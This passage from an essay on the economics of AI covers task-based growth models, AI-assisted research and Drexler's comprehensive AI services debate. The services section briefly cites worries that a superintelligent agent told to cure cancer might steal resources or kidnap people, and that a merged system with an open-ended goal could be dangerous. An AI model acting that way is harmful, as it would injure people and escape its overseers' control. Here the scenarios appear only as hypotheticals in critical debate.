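(people's improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth rate of the economy

If the ratio is above 1, growth keeps accelerating as long as no task needs people permanently. Under the historical pattern, the ratio is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7) ÷ 3, or just under 1. For the computer industry, where the automation rate is about 4 per cent, it is about 2. The rate that ChatGPT supplied therefore matters as much for the forecast as for the history. The historical ratio is also so close to 1 that small revisions can move it above that threshold. In the January draft it was above 1, and growth eventually reached at least 5 per cent in every scenario.

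Jones's figures in slides from May 2026 are slightly higher. Incomes are 15 per cent above the old trend, compared with 13 per cent in the March draft, and growth in the computer-like case reaches 13 per cent by 2040.

### Acemoglu's much smaller estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, also starts from tasks but looks only ten years ahead. He uses Hulten's theorem, which applies when costs fall by modest amounts. It implies that the productivity gain is approximately the share of the economy a technology affects multiplied by the average cost saving there. The elasticity of substitution does not appear in this formula, so his disagreement with more optimistic economists is not about weak links.

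*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* puts the gain at no more than 0.66 per cent over the whole decade. The calculation has three factors:

- AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, according to a 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania.
- Firms could profitably use AI for about 23 per cent of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks.
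- The average saving in those tasks would be about 14 per cent, which is the figure that the total of 0.66 per cent implies.

GDP would rise somewhat more than productivity, because higher productivity encourages investment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's range as 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over the decade, and MIT Sloan reports a figure close to 1 per cent.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs in 2024 and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year. That is about 7 per cent over ten years, ten times Acemoglu's estimate. The table shows the inputs his formula would need to reach their total. Only the top row contains his own inputs.

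| | Tasks AI could affect | Part of those worth doing with AI | Saving in those tasks | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 14% | 0.66% |
| Firms use AI for every task it could affect | 20% | 100% | 14% | nearly 3% |
| The same, with larger savings | 20% | 100% | 35% | 7% |
| AI does half of all tasks | 50% | 100% | 14% | 7% |

Larger savings alone can't close the gap. Even if AI did Acemoglu's 4.6 per cent of tasks at no cost, the formula would give a gain of only 4.6 per cent. To close the gap, firms would have to hand AI a much larger share of tasks than he assumes, so that share is the most important input.

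His 23 per cent is also the easiest figure to doubt. It comes from a study of computer vision tasks, such as inspecting products, and Acemoglu applies it to AI of every kind. Reading and writing text with a language model needs no cameras and much less custom equipment, so the profitable share is probably higher there. The 14 per cent could be too low or too high. Savings may grow as the systems improve, but the tasks that firms automate later may be harder and save less.

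*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out its most important channels. The objection is fair about the scope of his paper, but it doesn't show that the missing channels would add much within ten years. A ten-year window would also have missed most of the benefit of electric motors.

Acemoglu's estimate of AI's annual contribution to growth is about a sixth of steam's largest annual contribution to British growth. Aghion and Bunel's estimate is about equal to what computing added in 1974–90. Neither would come close to an industrial revolution within a decade, so the case for an AI industrial revolution depends on AI spreading to many more tasks after that.

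### Working around the weak link

Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task in a fixed way. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that firms would have strong reasons to aim their inventions at the bottleneck tasks, because those would be the expensive ones. Inventors improving the power loom did much the same when they worked on the jobs that weavers still did by hand.

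Inventors have been removing bottlenecks for two centuries, so the historical rate of automation already includes the effects. To expect faster growth than Jones and Tonetti do, one has to think that AI will make inventors better at removing bottlenecks than they were in the past. That is plausible, especially if AI does some of the inventing, but the historical record can't show whether it will happen.

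Firms can also eliminate a task instead of automating it. If customers photograph the damage to their homes, an insurance company needs fewer visits, even without a machine that can inspect a house. In the model, this would appear as a higher elasticity. The scope for such changes varies a good deal between industries. For example, there is no obvious way to redesign the care of a confused patient at night so that nobody has to be there.

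Coey's other main criticism is that Jones and Tonetti assume each task is done either by a person or by a machine. In practice people often use AI as a tool, and an electrician with a good diagnostic program may finish a job sooner. In the office example, making the tasks free raised GDP by 18 per cent with the displaced workers idle. Making people and machines 18 per cent more productive in all the other tasks would add another 18 per cent, without fully automating any of them. Narrow AI could therefore add as much through modest tools for nurses, builders and drivers as through unlimited office work.

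### Could automation come much faster?

The rate of automation may change. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues this against a later version of the model, in which the elasticity σ is 0.2 and growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then. He thinks that by about 2030 machines will do most of the work that still needs people, including electrical wiring and dementia care wherever the economy needs them, and that energy will then be the main constraint on growth. On that view the elasticity hardly matters, because a low elasticity slows growth only while people do the scarce tasks.

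He is right that the historical data could not show such a change, since the series that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023. His evidence is mostly that AI systems have improved quickly on tests of cognitive work. He claims that the pattern will extend to physical work, where he believes ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle, but that inference is much weaker. A robot that folds shirts well in a laboratory may still be too slow, fragile or expensive for a hospital, and Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the American military's 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

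*GATE* (2025), an economic model that the research group Epoch AI hosts online, lets people test such assumptions by changing the numbers. Automation in the model depends on growth in computing power and on better algorithms instead of on the historical trend. This suits AI better than a trend fitted to tractors and machine tools, but users still have to guess how much computing power it takes to automate a given task.

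Bayesian Investor's forecast of fast automation also depends on AI that can transfer what it learns from one task to another. He thinks modern systems can do this, so a robot could soon do general labour about as well as a typical person. If engineers had to develop a separate machine for each job, he would have no reason to expect the old rate of automation to change so abruptly.

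## Can narrow AI speed up invention?

Narrow AI has already sped up parts of research, such as working out protein shapes, but nobody has shown that it has sped up invention across the economy. Making one existing task cheaper raises output once, while helping people invent can raise growth for years. Acemoglu's small estimate of AI's effect does not account for faster invention.

### Inventing a method of invention

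In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as the invention of a method of inventing. Breeders crossed inbred lines of maize to get higher-yielding plants. They could repeat the procedure to produce a variety suited to each farming area, whereas a single new variety would have helped the farmers of only one region.

Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern applied the idea to AI in 2018. One of their comparisons was the optical lens, which was useful in spectacles but probably did far more for the world in microscopes and telescopes. Most research tools, such as hybrid breeding, serve only a few fields. Cockburn and his co-authors argued that deep learning, in which neural networks learn patterns from large amounts of data, might serve almost any field with enough data. They also expected firms to race for control of the most valuable datasets.

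A method of invention can be general even if each system built with it is narrow. For example, one neural network might predict the shapes of proteins and another the stability of crystals, and neither could do the other's task.

### Why ideas get harder to find

Economists describe invention with an idea production function, which relates new ideas to research effort and to what people already know. A common version, based on work that Charles Jones published in 1995, is

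ΔA = δ × S^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, ΔA is the amount added to it in a year, S is research effort, and δ is how productive that effort is. λ is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's research. β measures how much harder the next improvement becomes as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

ΔA/A = δ × S^λ ÷ A^β

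If β is above zero, technology grows at a steady rate only if research effort keeps increasing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors that this is true of industries from agriculture to semiconductors. In the best-known example, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip at the usual pace has come to take about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

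A single research tool doesn't raise growth permanently. Suppose research effort grows by 3 per cent a year and technology by 1 per cent, which implies a β of 3 if λ is 1. A new tool then makes every researcher twice as productive. Growth jumps to 2 per cent, but ideas now get harder to find more quickly, so growth falls to about 1.4 per cent after 20 years and eventually returns to 1 per cent. Technology ends up 26 per cent higher than without the tool. That is still a large gain, but faster growth lasts only if the tool keeps improving or other tools follow it.

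### The steps that people still do

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that research has weak links too. As machines make some steps cheap, laboratories spend a growing share of their budgets on the steps that people still do, and progress depends increasingly on how fast those steps improve.

Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, makes a milder version of the argument. The model splits research into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. It multiplies the productivity of the four stages to get the productivity of research as a whole, so a stage that fails completely stops everything, but a tenfold gain at any one stage makes the whole process ten times as productive. Experience with research tools suggests that this overstates the benefit of improving a single stage. Computers can invert in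 a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime to invert by hand, but progress in understanding economics has not sped up nearly as much.

That example comes from Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, who worked out how much AI could speed up a field whose research budget is fixed. If AI becomes infinitely good at the steps it already performs, research speeds up by the factor

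(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

This is the earlier formula for an economy whose displaced workers find new jobs, with s now the share of research spending on those steps and σ the elasticity of substitution between steps. Here, the laboratory spends the money it saves on the remaining steps. In rich countries, about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. With s at one-third and σ at 0.5, infinitely good machines would make research 2.25 times as fast. But much of that third pays for buildings, materials and instruments, which AI can't replace. If AI could take over only half of that third, research would be 1.44 times as fast.

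Much larger gains require AI to take over work that researchers now do. The table shows the greatest possible speed-up under Jones's assumptions if machines were infinitely good at every step they performed.

| Share of researchers' present tasks that machines take over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 80% | 56 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

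Jones counts a tenfold speed-up as transformative, by analogy with the industrial revolution. Machines would have to take over slightly more than half of researchers' tasks before this was possible. If they took over 80 per cent, they would need to be only about ten times as productive as today's research machines.

The value of 0.5 for σ comes mainly from a study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated that σ was below 1 in all of the hundreds of scientific and technological fields they examined, and close to 0.5 in the typical field. But their study compared teams made up of different people, not laboratories with better or worse machines, so the result may not apply to AI. Jones also notes that the speed-ups are immediate effects and would probably shrink over time as ideas got harder to find.

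### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, developed by Google DeepMind, is the best test of what a narrow system can do for science. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, and it does nothing outside a small family of such tasks. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and finding the shape of just one could take biologists months or years in the laboratory.

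Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awards the prize, said they had used AlphaFold to predict the structure of virtually all of the 200 million known proteins, and that more than two million people in 190 countries had used it.

These figures show that scientists find AlphaFold useful, but not how much more they have discovered. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes a study by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein that comes closer to answering that. Hill and Stein compared proteins whose structure was unknown before AlphaFold2 with proteins whose structure biologists had already worked out. Basic research on the first group increased relative to research on the second. This is good evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists studied, but weaker evidence that they discovered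 more in total, because some of them may have switched from one protein to another.

AlphaFold is likely to have a much smaller effect on new medicines than on structural biology. To design a cancer drug, researchers need to know a protein's structure, which mutation causes the disease and how chemical changes to the protein affect its behaviour. They then have to find a compound that blocks the protein without serious side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people. Jones concludes that AlphaFold's huge gains on its own task do not by themselves speed up drug design very much. If finding protein structures took 5 per cent of the cost of developing a drug, making them free would speed up the whole process by about 11 per cent, with σ at 0.5. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, but the gain would be modest even if the true share were twice as large.

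DeepMind trained AlphaFold on well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had determined by experiment over about half a century and placed in a public database. Researchers could also easily check a prediction by comparing it with a structure found in the laboratory. Few research problems have so many known answers, so AlphaFold's success may be hard to repeat with other narrow systems.

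### AI use and scientific output

Bazzichi and colleagues also cite a much broader study by Hao and co-authors, which used data on scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. In the natural sciences, researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics studied narrowed by 4.63 per cent. Most of the period came before chatbots, so much of the AI in the study was probably narrow.

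The threefold difference almost certainly overstates how much AI helped the scientists who used it. Scientists in large, well-funded laboratories may already have been more productive and quicker to adopt AI. Paper counts are also an imperfect measure of discovery, because a scientist who writes three times as many papers may be splitting the same findings among them.

The narrowing is a reason to be cautious about the idea production function, which treats all research effort as alike. AI works best where data are plentiful, so it may draw researchers to questions that many others are already studying. That would lower λ, because more of them would duplicate each other's work. AlphaFold is a partial counterexample, since it drew attention to neglected proteins. AI has helped pharmaceutical firms find drugs faster, but mostly drugs of medium novelty and mostly in firms with enough expertise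 to reject false leads.

Economic models differ on whether AI will push research towards bolder ideas. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, a little automation encourages firms to combine distant fields. Under certain conditions, a lot of automation does the opposite, because rivals replace each invention so quickly that a risky project no longer has time to pay off. In the economist Joshua Gans's models, by contrast, weak AI favours small steps within familiar fields, and only very capable AI encourages scientists to explore.

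### AI that works on AI

Much of the recent excitement about AI in research concerns AI companies using their own models to develop the next ones. These models are general; Anthropic's Claude models, for example, can write software, summarise a legal contract and plan an experiment. Success with this approach is therefore evidence about general models, and gives little evidence about whether narrow AI would be enough.

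The most impressive figures come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If leading 26 per cent of the work meant doing 26 per cent of the researchers' tasks, the speed-up under Jones's formula would be about four times at most.

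In the same month OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. According to the news site Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. In July OpenAI had said that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This reflects greater use of the models but doesn't measure how much faster its research is going.

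Evidence from outside the companies is scarcer and less favourable. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, AI tools slowed experienced software developers down, although the developers believed they had worked faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the result is no longer a good guide to their usefulness, but it still gives reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. That caution applies to METR's 2026 survey, in which technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

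Studies of AI doing research alone have had mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite one in which researchers rated AI's ideas highly compared with people's. In another, which followed four attempts at autonomous research, the AI showed weaknesses in choosing what to do and in doing it.

### Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. It could if

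(return to research effort) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI ability from better algorithms) > 1

They set the first term at 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both been roughly tripling every year. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Doubling the algorithms' efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score, which makes the third term about 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

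Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent a point. The estimate relies on a survey in which Anthropic's own staff said that Claude made them four times as productive, an answer the researchers think was very probably too high. It spreads that fourfold gain over 16 points, the difference in score between the newer model and one released in early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing. On these numbers, AI is not yet speeding up AI research enough for that research to keep accelerating, although the gain per point seems to be rising.

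The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. One cited estimate is that they now improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. Other estimates are closer to 2.5-fold a year, which would raise the threshold to about 18 per cent.

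Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a similarly uncertain result with a different model. He separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does with each unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, progress depends on the tasks that people still do, while a growing share of tasks alone spreads a fixed supply of computing power over more work. Both have to improve fast enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, which happened in 49 per cent of his simulations. It never happened in those with the slowest progress in efficiency, but it did in 85 per cent of those with the fastest. The model leaves out the computing power that AI companies need for experiments, which could be an important bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research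 computing in 2024.

Even if AI research sped up, the rest of the economy might not. Cunningham and colleagues think AI would first improve quickly at work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and more slowly at messier work.

### Explosive growth or a bottleneck?

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are much more optimistic about the wider economy. By explosive growth they mean growth whose rate keeps rising. Their model has two feedback loops. Discoveries in one field make research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation where software research is fully automated, along with 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, output becomes infinite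 within six years. They add that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances fast enough.

This is compatible with Jones's argument, because each of his calculations holds the share of research left to people fixed, while Davidson and colleagues consider a share that keeps shrinking. Suppose AI had unlimited ability at the tasks it did, and halved the share left to people every ten years. With σ at 0.5, effective research effort would quadruple every decade. If β were 3, as in the earlier example, technology would grow by about 4.7 per cent a year. That rate would be far higher than in any rich country's history, but steady. It would keep rising only if better technology made each halving come sooner than the last.

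The disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues' simulation assumes that AI already does all software research, which removes the bottleneck in the field that drives the result. That is a very strong assumption, even though the 5 per cent for other sectors sounds cautious.

Jones's case is strongest for research that depends on the physical world, and some enthusiasts partly agree. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, but predicts a smaller speed-up in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. Jones expects such fields to be weak links in the economy as a whole too. In their review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek found that automating research alone may not transform growth, but automating all production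 would.

Estimates of whether a feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress also differ by type of loop. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives subjective estimates of about 50 per cent for better software alone, about 65 per cent for better chip technology and about 80 per cent for producing more chips. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the assumption in growth models that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, because a million AI researchers may not find a million useful things to do at once. It still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion eventually.

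A much smaller acceleration could still matter a great deal. Jones points out that if productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, living standards would multiply nearly 50-fold in 150 years instead of about 15-fold. His formula gives 2.6 per cent growth if AI makes research 1.44 times as fast without taking over any of the researchers' own tasks. But he also says the gain from a single improvement would fade, so AI would have to keep improving for 150 years to sustain that growth.

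Enough narrow systems could together take over more than half of the researchers' tasks in a field. AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can do this for a task with plenty of data and answers that are easy to check. Choosing a promising question or working out why an experiment failed usually involves neither. Companies are now trying to automate that work with general models, though people could still use those models as AI services.

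## Could many separate AI services do the work of one general agent?

Separate AI services could probably do most of the work people imagine a general agent doing, as long as somebody or something sets their goals, connects their results and deals with surprises. The engineer Eric Drexler made the fullest case for this in 2019. Critics replied that a single agent would be cheaper to run and better at hard problems. Events since then have supported parts of both positions. AI companies built general models instead of the specialised ones Drexler expected, but people still often use them for one bounded task at a time.

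### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues against a common picture of advanced AI, in which one system learns to improve itself, overtakes people at everything and pursues goals of its own. He starts instead from how engineers produce AI systems. Researchers pick a problem, decide what range of solutions a computer should search, choose a way of scoring them, and then run and test the search. People do each of these steps, so if AI gradually takes over human tasks, it will take over these too. By 2017 programs were already finding better designs for neural networks, although people still had to define the range of designs to search.

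This process produces AI services. Rohin Shah's (2019) summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* describes them as limited in the time and resources they use and in the results they deliver. A service may still know a great deal. A very good translation program might need to understand history, psychology and chemistry, but it takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. It doesn't need to know how to build AI systems, because a separate development process built it and can test it thoroughly before anyone uses it.

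Services can also develop other services. One might interpret a customer's request and another ask for clarification, while others design a program, test it, monitor its use and upgrade it. When no service can handle a task, the development services train a new one or combine several existing ones. Drexler pictures the possible tasks as a surface and the services as tiles that cover more and more of it. He calls the end point "comprehensive AI services" because the services together could learn to do anything a general agent could, although no single service could do everything.

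Agents are an optional product in this model. A self-driving car is a limited kind of agent, since it perceives the road and acts. The manufacturer collects data from all the cars, trains the software centrally, tests it and sends out an update, instead of leaving each car to learn from its own experience. A thousand cars can gather experience a thousand times as fast as one. Drexler expects people to want many agents like this, but he doesn't think AI progress depends on building a general one.

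Drexler claims that AI could cover nearly all tasks without any one system that pursues broad goals. A complete set of services would be as general as a general agent, but he does not claim that a handful of narrow tools would be enough.

### What economists' task models leave open

Economists' models of the gains from automation can't show whether Drexler is right. Jones and Tonetti's model and Acemoglu's estimate both count the tasks that machines do and the gains on each, but neither has a term for whether one machine or thousands do the work. These models would give the same output whether one general agent or 10,000 separate programs did 80 per cent of an economy's work, if the cost were the same.

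Separate services may require more human work than a general agent, though, because someone has to connect them. Suppose that a market report consists of ten tasks that each take a person an hour. Ten services then do the tasks almost for free, but a person spends six minutes checking each result and passing it on. The report now takes one hour of human time instead of ten, so the person can produce ten times as many. If each check takes 20 minutes, the person can produce only three times as many. With a general agent that needed a single six-minute check at the end, the person could produce a hundred times as many.

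An economist who counted only the original ten tasks would call all three cases full automation. That count would leave out the work of connecting services, which is a potential weak link. The argument for a general agent is largely that it would remove this work.

### Launching a drug with a chain of services

Other writers had used medical research to illustrate the danger of general agents, worrying that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replied that nobody would treat medical research as a single task for one system, because it draws on so many kinds of expertise and involves managers, doctors, patients and regulators.

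The table shows how a company might launch a drug using separate AI services. The chain is hypothetical and assumes better services than today's at several stages.

| Stage | What a service delivers | What remains to be decided | Who or what could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a disease | Likely cost, number of patients and chance of success for 50 projects | Which project to fund | The company's directors |
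| Finding a compound | A ranked list of 200 candidates | How many to make and test | A fixed rule based on score and budget |
| Laboratory and animal tests | A plan for the tests and an analysis of the results | What to do if the results contradict the predictions | A scientist or an agent |
| Trials in patients | A trial design, suitable volunteers and daily safety checks | When to pause, and what caused an unexpected illness | A fixed rule for pausing, then doctors and scientists |
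| Approval | A draft application | Whether the benefits outweigh the harms | The regulator's staff |
| Manufacture | A production schedule and stock forecasts | What to do if a supplier fails | A fixed rule for small shortages, a manager or an agent for large ones |

People have to set the goal at the start, because the choice depends on what the company wants and how much risk it will accept. Drexler notes that law and institutional rules typically require human oversight of treatment and of experiments on living subjects, so a general agent would not remove people from these later stages either.

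Fixed procedures can make most of the connections between services. If the chain's designers know in advance what the compound-finding service will produce, ordinary software can pass its list to the next stage. This works less well when a later stage reveals a mistake in an earlier one.

Surprises are the hardest part of the work for separate services to handle. Suppose that in the sixth month of a trial, three patients at one hospital develop liver damage. A fixed rule can stop the doses, but finding the cause may require comparing the patients' other medicines, checking a batch of pills for contamination and investigating whether the body turns the drug into something toxic. A separate service could answer each of these questions, but something has to think of them and decide what to ask next. A general agent would be useful here, but a scientist with access to the services could also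 do it. The scientist might take a few days longer, which matters little in a trial that lasts for years.

An agent would have a bigger advantage in a supermarket's supply chain than in the drug trial. Separate services might forecast sales, order stock and plan lorry routes, but if a port closed overnight, thousands of orders would have to change by morning. A mistake might spoil some fruit, and the law wouldn't require a person to approve each order. Much of the economy is more like the supermarket, so companies would have good reasons to use agents even if services could do most of the work.

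### Do tools give way to agents?

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push people to replace tools with agents. He defines a tool as an AI system that only provides information, as a map application does when it suggests a route, and leaves people to decide and act. An agent takes the actions itself.

His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that resembles the weak-link formula when no task can replace another. If a human supervisor causes half the delay in a trading program's decisions, those decisions can never become more than twice as fast while the supervisor stays. As the AI improves, the company gains more by removing the supervisor, even if the AI is worse in some other respect.

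Chess is his best example. When people first teamed up with computers, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that the programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing the programs' opening moves.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, or which experiment to run next, can learn more from the same effort. An agent can also behave like a tool by only answering questions, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool.

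These are strong arguments against having a person approve every action, but Drexler doesn't require that. A program that buys and sells shares for one day, within limits its owner has set, acts without approval and is still a service in his sense. Many of the actions that Gwern says make AI more intelligent, such as choosing which part of an image to examine, also take place inside a bounded task. The argument that an agent can always act as a tool also leaves out the cost of building the agent and the risk that it will act when it shouldn't.

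Drexler agrees that AI will make decisions that have to be fast, such as launching a defensive missile. He expects people to keep control of long-term strategy, because an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also give people excellent options to choose from. A strategy can also include quick responses that people approved in advance. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, but that strategy allows for a very rapid counterstrike.

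Chess is evidence against part of this reply, since people who chose among good moves eventually made the results worse. But everyone in a chess game agrees on the aim, whereas the directors of a drug company have to decide what the company should try to achieve, and a better forecast can't fully settle that. People may therefore keep choosing goals for much longer than they keep choosing methods.

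Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist.

### One system or many?

A different objection is that a single system would be better at the work itself. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) argues that many complex tasks don't split into separate parts. While writing the essay, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on a wide range of other knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would hold that understanding and pass it to another that wrote essays.

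Ngo adds that people use mostly the same mental abilities for nearly all their tasks. If many services need the same abilities, it would be more efficient to build those abilities once, in a single system that learns new tasks quickly. He also doubts that engineers can divide up thinking as well as a network can learn to organise itself.

Shah makes a similar point about end-to-end training, in which developers train one network to go from raw input to final result instead of joining separately designed parts. This approach had already become dominant in computer vision and language processing. He expects services to come first because structured approaches need less computing power, but he expects a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone can build one.

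Drexler replies that end-to-end training suits a task with one measure of success, but he sees no single objective that would train a general system to hold a witty conversation, drive a car and do research well. He also thinks that separately trained skills carry over better to new situations. For example, a car that learned only from driving would rarely see a child chase a ball into the road. It would do better with a separate model of how people behave, which could learn from playgrounds, where children chase balls all the time.

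That was a reasonable reply in 2019, but large language models have weakened it. Training a model on one task, predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, turned out to give it useful skills in a very wide range of other tasks. Developers then train the models further for conversation, programming and other uses.

Ngo's most important objection is that the system coordinating the others would need a broad understanding of the world to combine services for unfamiliar tasks, and would have to carry out and monitor plans over long periods. He suspects that such a coordinator would in effect be a goal-directed agent. He guesses that Drexler would propose building the coordinator from bounded services too, in which case they disagree about whether that design could compete. In the drug example, a system that ran the whole programme for years and investigated every surprise by itself would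 be a general agent, even if its developer sold it as a service.

Wei Dai, who debated the model with Shah, asked how anyone could build a service to judge how disruptive a new technology would be, since there are few past cases to learn from. If a general reasoning system could do it, that system could also replace many of the narrower services. Shah replied that he had no detailed account of how such a service would work.

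Ngo nevertheless finds it broadly plausible that AI services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single system can do nearly everything better than people. He imagines, for example, a program that learns from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do. This concession matters more for the economy than his objections do, because output could rise several-fold if services did most cognitive work, though the remaining physical work and coordination would limit the gains. Ngo and Drexler disagree mainly about what would happen after that.

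### The demand for open-ended agents

Companies may want general agents even if services can do the job. Ngo describes a chief executive who can't improve on the strategy one AI system recommends or on the way another carries it out. The company has no reason to keep the executive, so it merges the systems and gives the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler considers this outcome dangerous and more relevant than other threats.

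Drexler argues that general agents would offer "no compelling value" beyond what services provide, but he thinks somebody will probably build one unless actively prevented, because so many people want to. He also acknowledges that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents.

Strong demand for general agents is a good reason to expect them, but it doesn't show that the economy needs them to change radically. In the market report example, services with six-minute checks save nine of the ten hours, and a general agent saves another 54 minutes. A competitive firm would probably switch to the agent to save those 54 minutes, but the services would already have removed most of the work.

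### What happened after 2020

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Within a few years developers were using one general model for translation, summarising, programming and many other tasks that had needed separate systems.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who still agrees with much of Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services (CAIS), has made the most useful criticism of it in light of these changes. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), he writes that Drexler's report gave him the impression that developers would train a new system for every task, starting with the cheapest tasks to automate. That would be very wasteful now that training is so expensive. Developers instead train a foundation model, a large model that learns from broad data, and then adapt it to particular tasks with a little extra training.

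Barnett illustrates the difference with invented figures. Suppose automating each task separately costs $1 trillion. Automating 100 tasks would then cost $100 trillion, and companies would do it slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but all 100 together cost only about $1.1 trillion. Automation could therefore go from almost nothing to almost everything fairly quickly.

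This is a reason to doubt that automation will continue at its historical rate, since inventors developed most earlier machines for one job at a time. Barnett is cautious about how sudden the change would be, because models become more general gradually. He guesses that training a model to do almost everything people do would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much computing power as training one to automate a few valuable tasks. That range is so wide that the transition could take a few years or several decades.

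Barnett also expects only a few companies to supply the best foundation models, because the initial cost is so high. Many services would then be built on the same model and might share its faults. Even so, he credits Drexler with correctly predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* disagreed, arguing that AI was moving towards one unified system and that ChatGPT was already more unified than readers of Drexler would have expected.

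Drexler reviewed his own report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought his abstract model fitted events quite well, but he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Language models had shown that one general technology could provide many distinct services, and that general ability makes it easier to produce specialists. He thought they had significantly weakened, but not refuted, his argument that a single general system would be too complicated. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful single agent would be more valuable or safer than a well-organised group of task-focused ones.

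The evidence supports a revised version of Drexler's model. He was wrong about how developers would produce services, but a customer who asks for a translation still gets a bounded result, even when a general model produces it. General models have also made the coordinator easier to build, because the same system can plan a job, do parts of it and call other programs for the rest.

### When a small model is worth having

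Barnett argues that companies would have a reason to use specialised models even if one model could do everything, because a general model costs more each time it runs. A company that has adapted a model to one task will want to shrink it as far as it can while keeping the results acceptable. He thinks translation could run on far less computing power than a chief executive's work, which requires very general abilities.

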